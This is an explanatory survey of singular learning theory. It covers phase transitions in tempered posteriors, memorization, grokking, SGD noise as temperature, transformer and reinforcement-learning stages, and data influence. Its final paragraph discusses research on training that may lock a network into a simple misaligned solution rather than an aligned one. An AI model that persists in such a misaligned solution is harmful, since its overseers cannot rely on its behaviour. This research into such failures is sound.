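The agreement is less precise than it looks. The formulas for the two polygons imply that the difference in their losses on one example has a standard deviation of about 0.17. At n = 600, the evidence for one over the other thus varies by about 4 between datasets, and ten datasets can locate the transition only to within about a hundred examples. The printed likelihood also uses half the squared error, while the table lists the full squared error. Halving the table's losses would move the predicted transition to about 1,320, so either the sampler used the full error or the agreement is partly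 luck.

Chen and colleagues varied only the sample size. A temperature sweep could give a somewhat different threshold, because the 5-gon has six tied versions, one for each input it can ignore. In 600 examples, each input is active about 100 times on average, but the rarest is typically active only about 87 times. Ignoring the rarest input instead of an average one lowers the total loss by about 4 units, which is more than the constant term from the prior. A very warm posterior on a huge dataset would get almost none of this reduction, so it would leave the 5-gon earlier. It would also lack the fit to noise, which would make it leave later.

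### Changing the target, and changing the temperature

The preferred phase can also change at fixed n and β if ΔL changes. Chen and colleagues cite work by Liam Carroll that demonstrates such transitions in two-layer ReLU networks. In one demonstration, the true function came from two hidden units, and Carroll rotated their weight vectors toward each other until a single unit could replace both. The student network also had two units. A solution that uses both needs nine parameters and one with a single effective unit needs five, so by the regular count λ differs by 2.

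The posterior switched to one-unit solutions before the true units had fully merged. At that point, one-unit solutions were still somewhat less accurate, but the difference was too small to justify four more parameters. More data or a higher β would delay the switch. The Gaussian prior may have favored the simpler solution, although the result also held under a wider prior, where sampling was less stable.

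In Carroll's second demonstration, the networks had three units that could be arranged in two ways. As Carroll changed the true function so that one arrangement could no longer reproduce it, that arrangement gradually lost its posterior mass.

*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* shows structure changing with temperature while the data stay fixed. Cooling drove the second singular value of the coefficient matrix toward zero in a low-rank regression, and reduced the effective number of active units in a network with ten hidden units. These structures become simpler as nβ grows, unlike the polygons, which become more complex. This is probably because a random draw from the prior uses every unit to some extent, and data are needed to switch off the surplus ones. The number of active units is therefore not a substitute for λ.

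Competition between two phases can explain the peaks in fluctuation that the same experiments found. In the example with ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 2, uncertainty about the phase adds about 40 to the heat capacity at the threshold. The background level is roughly λ, so the peak would be easy to see for a network with a λ of 10 but not for one with a λ in the thousands. The peak appears only if the sampler can cross between the phases.

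### The memorization floor

Cooling can also bring in solutions that reflect no structure in the data source. Vaintrob illustrates this with a deliberately simple task, sorting strings of ten letters by their prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 letters, the task is to say whether a string starts with any of a list of exceptional prefixes. One of these has a single letter, 100 have two letters, 10,000 have three, and so on. The exceptional prefixes of each length cover 1% of all strings:

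| Prefix length | Exceptional prefixes | Accuracy gained per prefix | Appearances of each in a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻² | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |

Storing any prefix adds about the same complexity, so an efficient learner starts with the short ones. Ignoring logarithms, a posterior adds a rule when the rule's gain exceeds about 1/(nβ).

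But a learner with a finite dataset can always memorize a single example instead. This raises training accuracy by 1/n and takes about as much storage as one prefix. With a million examples, memorizing one raises accuracy as much as learning a three-letter prefix and a hundred times as much as learning a four-letter one. Memorized examples therefore obscure structures that raise accuracy by less than 1/n.

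Suppose we cool the posterior for a million examples to β = 10,000, giving an effective sample size of ten billion. In ten billion real examples, each exceptional four-letter prefix would appear about 100 times, so one rule per prefix could replace about 100 memorized strings. In the actual million examples, about 10,000 strings start with such a prefix, but almost all have different prefixes. The cold posterior can fit these strings one at a time without getting better at predicting new ones.

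The same thing follows from the free energy. Memorizing an example that otherwise has a loss of ℓ lowers the training loss by ℓ/n. Multiplying by nβ cancels the n, so memorizing is worthwhile when

$$\beta\,\ell>\Delta\lambda\,\log(n\beta).$$

If ℓ = 5 and memorizing adds one half to λ, the threshold is β ≈ 0.9 for 10,000 examples and β ≈ 1.4 for a million. Memorization therefore has a threshold mainly in β, unlike a structure in the source, which has one in nβ.

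### Reading circuits from a temperature sweep

Above the memorization floor, a temperature sweep might separate a trained network's *circuits*, the parts that each perform one subtask. Raising the temperature should first remove the circuits that reduce loss the least relative to their complexity. Vaintrob predicts that in simple networks the measured learning coefficient will stay flat over a range of temperatures and then change where a group of similarly efficient circuits disappears.

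For circuits that each add 2 to λ, the critical-sample-size equation gives these thresholds:

| Loss saved | Critical nβ | β with 10,000 examples | β with a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.009 | 0.00009 |
| 0.01 | 1,460 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| 0.001 | 19,800 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 248,000 | 25 | 0.25 |

With 10,000 examples, a temperature sweep could show the first two circuits clearly, but the other two would appear only where memorization has already begun. With a million examples, all four would appear above the temperature at which memorization begins. The location of a threshold gives only the ratio of Δλ to ΔL, but the size of the step in heat capacity would give Δλ itself, because at low β the heat capacity between transitions is about the total λ.

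In a large language model the steps may be too close together to see, which would fit the smooth growth of the estimates in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues also compared those estimates with a circuit of 26 components that match brackets, which they had identified by intervening on the network. They measured how much removing each component changed the predictions at successive checkpoints.

The low-temperature estimate doesn't seem to track circuits. Its changes had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with changes in importance for the 26 components inside the circuit, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components growing stronger along directions the data already constrain, which a count of directions can't detect. Their estimate uses a quadratic approximation around the trained weights, so it could not have shown a move to another phase.

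### Grokking on a fixed dataset

In *grokking*, a network memorizes its training examples and starts to generalize only long after its training error has nearly reached zero. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this to competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favors whichever circuit produces confident outputs with smaller weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, while a generalizing circuit doesn't, so there is a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

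Their experiments confirmed two predictions of this account. A network that had already generalized went back to memorizing when they continued training it on a dataset much smaller than the critical size. With a dataset near the critical size, test accuracy improved late in training but reached only 83% in one example.

Their theory also predicts that the critical dataset size does not depend on the weight decay α. This bears on whether temperature can stand in for dataset size, because minimizing the average loss plus (α/2)‖w‖² finds the peak of a tempered posterior. With a Gaussian prior of variance s², the effective sample size of that posterior is 1/(αs²). Changing α is therefore equivalent to changing the temperature, so by this prediction temperature should not affect the critical dataset size.

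A free-energy calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose both solutions fit the training data perfectly. The memorizing one has a λ of one half per example, and the generalizing one has a λ of 500 for any dataset. Their free energies then differ by

$$\Big(\frac n2-500\Big)\log(n\beta),$$

which changes sign at n = 1,000 for any β (as long as nβ is above 1). Cooling strengthens the posterior's existing preference, and only a different number of real examples can reverse it.

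*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also keeps the dataset fixed, and it explicitly does not equate sample size with training time. It uses the learning coefficient to rank solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and it attributes the timing of moves between them to the optimizer. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, found that free-energy differences only weakly predict the time to grok.

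The basin-selection study trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy improved, even though the estimate used only training data. This is consistent with the network moving from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower λ. Total curvature also rose and fell at first, but it rose again after the network had generalized, while λ kept falling until it leveled off.

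The study's exact formulas do not establish this ranking. For this network, they give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution and about 80,900 for a generic generalizing solution. The two estimates aren't comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only output weights. The study also allows for a trained solution that uses fewer distinct hidden units, which would lower the second estimate, bringing it below 27,100 with fewer than about 340 units. For now, the evidence for the ranking is the measured rise and fall of λ.

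### Which orderings should match

Chen and colleagues derive the rule that, when constant terms are small, each successive phase transition reduces loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before. A phase that would break this rule never becomes dominant. For example, the 5⁺-gon would overtake the 5-gon only at about n = 1,600, long after the 6-gon has become dominant. The rule doesn't involve β, so a warm temperature sweep and a sweep over real sample sizes should show the same phases in the same order.

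This requires that the phases keep the same losses and learning coefficients as n changes, and that their thresholds are far enough apart. Suppose two independent structures each add 2 to λ, and one lowers the loss by 0.01 while the other lowers it by 0.008. Their thresholds are about 1,460 and 1,890 examples. In about a third of real datasets of 1,650 examples, the evidence is stronger for the structure that lowers the loss less, but a warm posterior on a million examples would almost never rank the two in that order.

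Below β = 1, well-separated structures should therefore appear in the same order whether β or the sample size varies. For closer structures, the order as β varies should match the typical order across datasets. Above β = 1 the match is unreliable, as it was for specialization in student networks, which no amount of cooling could produce when there were too few examples.

Memorization can appear late as temperature falls but early as sample size grows. As the posterior on a large dataset cools, the structures that the data support appear first and memorized exceptions appear last. On a grokking task at β = 1, the posterior favors memorization when the dataset is small, and the general rule replaces it once there are enough examples.

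## From tempered posteriors to networks trained by gradient descent

In practice, people rarely sample from a posterior and instead train a single network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). To apply the theory of phases to such a network, researchers also treat increasing training time as a growing sample size or a falling temperature. Part of the case for doing so is that the noise in SGD closely resembles the noise in Langevin sampling.

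### Batch noise as a temperature

SGD repeats the update $w\leftarrow w-\eta\nabla L_B(w)$, where η is the learning rate and L_B the average loss on a random batch of B examples. The batch gradient differs from the full gradient by noise of variance s²/B, where s² is the variance of one example's gradient. Suppose that s² is the same in every direction and at every w. SGD is then a Langevin sampler with a flat prior, and matching the two updates gives

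$$n\beta=\frac{2B}{\eta s^2}.$$

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the temperature in this special case as proportional to η/B, so a larger learning rate η or a smaller batch size B raises it. The effective sample size does not depend on the size of the dataset. With η = 0.1, B = 100 and s² = 1, it is 2,000 whether the dataset has ten thousand examples or a million.

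Real gradient noise is not uniform. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites a result of Chaudhari and Soatto that SGD settles into a distribution governed by the training loss if and only if the noise is the same in all directions. A quadratic valley shows what happens otherwise. In a direction of curvature μ, the noise and the pull toward the minimum balance at a variance of ηs²/(2Bμ). If the model matches the data source, the gradient variance s² equals the curvature μ, so the two cancel and SGD spreads out equally in every direction. A tempered posterior spreads out more where the valley is flatter. For η = 0.1 and B = 100:

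| Curvature | Spread under SGD | Spread of a posterior with nβ = 2,000 | nβ that would match SGD | Steps for SGD to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.71 | 2 million | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 22 | 2 billion | 10 million |

So no single temperature describes SGD even in this simple valley. Most training runs would also end long before the weights had settled along the flattest directions, so their positions along those directions would still depend on where training started.

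Rescaling the gradient can correct the shape of the distribution that SGD samples from. *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space* (2018) studies natural gradient descent, which divides the gradient by a measure of curvature. If the network's predictions approach the true distribution, then near a minimum this method approaches a tempered posterior with T ≈ ηn/(2B) as the learning rate shrinks. The paper's ensembles had the lowest test loss when the batch size B was about ηn/2, which corresponds to T = 1. With 50,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.01, that is a batch of 250. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that momentum, a more common modification, changes only the scale of the distribution, not its shape.

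SGD's noise also depends on the network's weights. If the network fits every training example exactly under squared error, every example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and SGD stops moving, whereas a sampler drawing from a tempered posterior would keep moving. *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (2021) notes that the continuous-time approximation behind the ratio η/B becomes inaccurate at large learning rates, so the ratio is no longer a good summary of the noise there.

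When Wenzel and colleagues varied the batch size, both of their networks got their best test loss with the smallest batches, 32 images for one and 16 reviews for the other. They suggest that batch noise raises the effective temperature. That alone should shift the best nominal temperature without improving the best test loss, so the uneven shape of the noise may have helped. They mention this possibility but don't explore it.

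### Training time as sample size

Even without noise, training time can play the role of nβ. Take a linear model with a quadratic loss, and start gradient descent at the center of a Gaussian prior of variance s₀². After t steps, the weight in a direction of curvature μ has covered a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\mu t}$ of the distance to its best value. The tempered posterior's mean has covered $n\beta\mu s_0^2/(1+n\beta\mu s_0^2)$. If we set nβ = ηt/s₀², both fractions depend only on ημt:

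| ημt | Gradient descent | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% |

Both methods learn the steep directions first, and at about the same point. Whether training imitates cooling or adding data depends on how it uses its examples. Many passes over one dataset imitate cooling, because they bring the weights ever closer to the best fit for that dataset, including its noise. In a single pass over fresh examples, the number of examples grows with time and the noise averages out.

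Baldock and Marzari made the comparison with cooling explicit. They sampled a network of about 10,700 weights at many temperatures, using full-dataset gradients to avoid batch noise. The average test loss was lowest near T = 1 for training sets of 50 and 500 handwritten digits, and at a higher temperature for 5,000 digits. At low temperatures the network fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new digits. For annealing, they suggest cooling until the validation error starts to rise and then going back to the best weights found, which is early stopping with temperature in place of time.

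A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, though. During training it often plateaus and then drops suddenly, and researchers want to compare these drops with phase changes in the posterior.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies one such change in detail. Each input is a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x has eight coordinates and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The hidden vector of weights, called the task, stays the same within a sequence. A transformer predicts each y from the pairs before it, so it must infer the task as it goes. During training, the tasks come either from a fixed list of M vectors, with M between 1 and 32,768, or from an unlimited supply.

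Two methods do this well. *Ridge regression* estimates the task by penalized least squares and works for any task. The specialized method, *dMMSE*, compares the sequence with each of the M training tasks and averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit better. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks for any finite M but does badly on new ones.

The transformers had 2.65 million weights. What they learned depended on M:

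- With only a few tasks, they went straight to dMMSE.
- With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved on to dMMSE, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose again.
- With 182 or 256 tasks, they ended somewhere in between.
- With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by a tradeoff between loss and complexity, using the critical-sample-size equation with training time in place of n. As M grows, dMMSE's advantage in loss shrinks because a longer list of random tasks more closely resembles an unlimited supply. Its complexity also rises because it has to store the longer list. Both changes delay the switch. For example, halving a loss gap of 0.01 and doubling a complexity gap of 2 raises the critical sample size from about 1,460 to about 7,100.

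They tested the explanation by estimating the LLC of the fully trained networks. As the explanation requires, the estimate rose with M among the networks that ended at dMMSE, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the temporary ridge stage began to appear. However, it unexpectedly leveled off above M = 32, which may mean that the networks only approximate dMMSE. They also had to measure the LLC of ridge regression in networks trained on many tasks, since no network trained on 32 tasks ends at ridge regression.

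dMMSE amounts to memorizing a list, but this kind of memorization doesn't have a threshold in β alone. The M tasks recur in every new batch, so the list is a real structure in the data source, and with enough data the posterior should switch to dMMSE for any finite M. The networks with 362 or more tasks never made this switch. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including too little capacity, too little training, a declining ability to learn, and a genuine difference between training and Bayesian inference, but they reach no firm conclusion.

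### Stages in reinforcement learning

In November 2026, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards (*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*). They replaced the loss with the *regret*, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible one, and defined a tempered posterior over policies as before.

The intermediate stages of training are at best local minima of the regret. There, the free energy formula for real data needs a condition on the variance of the samples, and nobody has checked that condition for these stages. Elliott and colleagues therefore also use a *deterministic* free energy, with the population regret G(w) in place of its estimate from data:

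$$-\log\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta G(w)}\,dw.$$

The deterministic version has no sampling noise, needs no variance condition, and depends on n and β only through nβ. Their LLC estimator targets this version. They also bound its difference from the version with data near an optimal policy. The tempered normalizing constant lies between the deterministic ones at nβ/2 and 3nβ/2, up to a factor of $e^{\beta\xi^2/2}$, where ξ is the largest value of the rescaled sampling noise. This factor approaches 1 as β goes to zero, and the change in nβ shifts the free energy by at most about λ log 2. So in this setting, the theory of stages in effect describes posteriors with very small β.

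Their environment is an 11-by-11 grid with a mouse and a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a random cell otherwise, and reaching it in t steps earns γ^{t−1}. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, 23 of 25 networks passed through the same three stages. The rewards below are for idealized versions of each behavior, worked out from the rules of the game, and the LLC estimates are averages over the networks:

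| Behavior | Average reward | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 0.35 | 28 ± 6 |
| Head for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.49 | 126 ± 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 0.86 | 329 ± 85 |

The LLC jumped each time the regret dropped, as predicted. It also declined slowly during the last stage while the network's behavior stayed the same, which suggests that the network kept simplifying its internal solution.

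The numbers fit the posterior less well than the pattern does. In a posterior, each successive transition should gain less per unit of λ than the one before. But heading for the corner gains 0.14 for about 98 units, and going straight to the cheese gains a further 0.37 for about 203 more, which is a better rate. To leading order, the posterior would jump from random moves directly to the cheese at an nβ of about 5,000, and would never favor the corner. The LLC estimates vary a lot between networks and come from a single setting, nβ = 1,000, so this isn't conclusive. But it suggests that SGD visits the corner stage because that stage is easy to reach, not because the posterior favors it.

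Timing is also hard to match. Elliott and colleagues propose counting every episode seen so far as a sample. They trained on 9,600 episodes per step, and by their fitted formula the corner stage begins after about 990 steps, or 9.5 million episodes. With β = 1, the corner policy would overtake random moves in the posterior after only about 6,100 episodes. Rewards have no natural unit, so there is no special reason to use β = 1, and a β of about 0.0006 would reconcile the two numbers. Relative timing is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. A smaller γ penalizes wasted steps more, and the corner stage did begin sooner. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the gain from the corner policy by about 30%, so the stage should also have begun sooner, but it began about 200 steps later.

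### Examples whose influence changes

If a network learns in stages, the effect of a training example may depend on the stage. To measure this effect in a posterior, one can give each example its own inverse temperature β_i and change one of them. As β_i increases, the posterior average of the loss on example j changes at a rate equal to minus the posterior covariance between the losses on i and j. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses this rate, called the *Bayesian influence function*, to study training.

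When the posterior is split between two phases, with shares π and 1 − π, the covariance has an extra term,

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j,$$

where Δ_i is the difference in the average loss on example i between the phases. The term is largest when the split is even, and it can be positive or negative. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that influence would peak at transitions and could change sign.

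They tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of plants and animals. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, the dog example improves predictions about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, while the network is learning to tell mammals from birds, the dog example makes those predictions worse. Retraining without the dog example gave the same pattern. Briefly removing an example did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked.

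In the Pythia language models, the mutual influence of tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to grow around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. This agrees with earlier work on when these models learn to continue repeated patterns. In a small model, giving such patterns extra weight sped up the development of this ability much more when it was just beginning to form than earlier in training.

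The retraining experiments are good evidence that influence changes during SGD. They are weaker evidence about the posterior, because Lee and colleagues sampled with a strong restoring force around each checkpoint, so their sampler would rarely have visited two distant phases at once. The stages of a linear network also follow from the equations of gradient descent, without any posterior. Lee and colleagues describe the link between Bayesian learning and SGD, which never reaches equilibrium, as the main theoretical gap.

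### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues, who studied the polygon phases, conjecture that whenever a network moves from one phase to another during training, the posterior makes a transition between the same two phases at some sample size. They call this the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. A transition in the posterior need not appear in training, because a barrier or a long distance between the two phases may keep SGD from crossing.

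They trained the polygon network on 1,000 examples and started 400 of the runs from posterior samples at n = 100. The loss plateaued at values matching the phases they had classified, and the estimated LLC rose at each transition between phases. Their analysis suggests that all but two of the observed transitions have counterparts in the posterior. It was inconclusive for the other two, which occur at very high loss.

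The order and the end point differ, however. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD make the posterior's main transition, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. It went from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which never dominates the posterior. This is still consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that two phases trade places somewhere in the ranking. That requirement is weak, because any transition that lowers the loss and raises λ will meet it at some sample size if the leading terms decide the ranking. Grokking doesn't fit this pattern, since it lowers complexity at about the same training loss. Carroll and colleagues note that explaining grokking would require the smaller terms in the free energy.

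Some solutions are simple enough for the posterior to favor, but gradient descent almost never finds them. Suppose the inputs are 50 random bits and the label indicates whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A network with about 50 hidden units and 2,650 weights can compute this *parity*. Its λ is at most half its weight count, and it lowers the loss by nearly log 2, so the posterior should favor it by the time there are about 19,000 examples.

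The gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter. There are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, and the parities of any two are uncorrelated, so a nearly correct subset predicts no better than a coin flip. For a typical subset, the useful part of the squared gradient is therefore only about one part in 2⁵⁰, and detecting it above the sampling noise would take around 10¹⁵ examples. Training can succeed if the subset has only two or three bits, because there are few candidates. Langevin sampling follows the same gradients and would miss the large parities too, so such solutions could exist even when SGD and a sampled posterior agree.

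Part of an argument about AI alignment depends on this step. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that at small n a posterior can favor a simple, misaligned solution over a more complex, aligned one with lower loss. To apply this to real training, they assume that SGD at step t favors the same solutions as the posterior at some n that increases with t. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favors. If training can get stuck in a simple solution, as it seems to have done with ridge regression, the misaligned solution could last well beyond the sample size at which the posterior would start to favor the aligned one.
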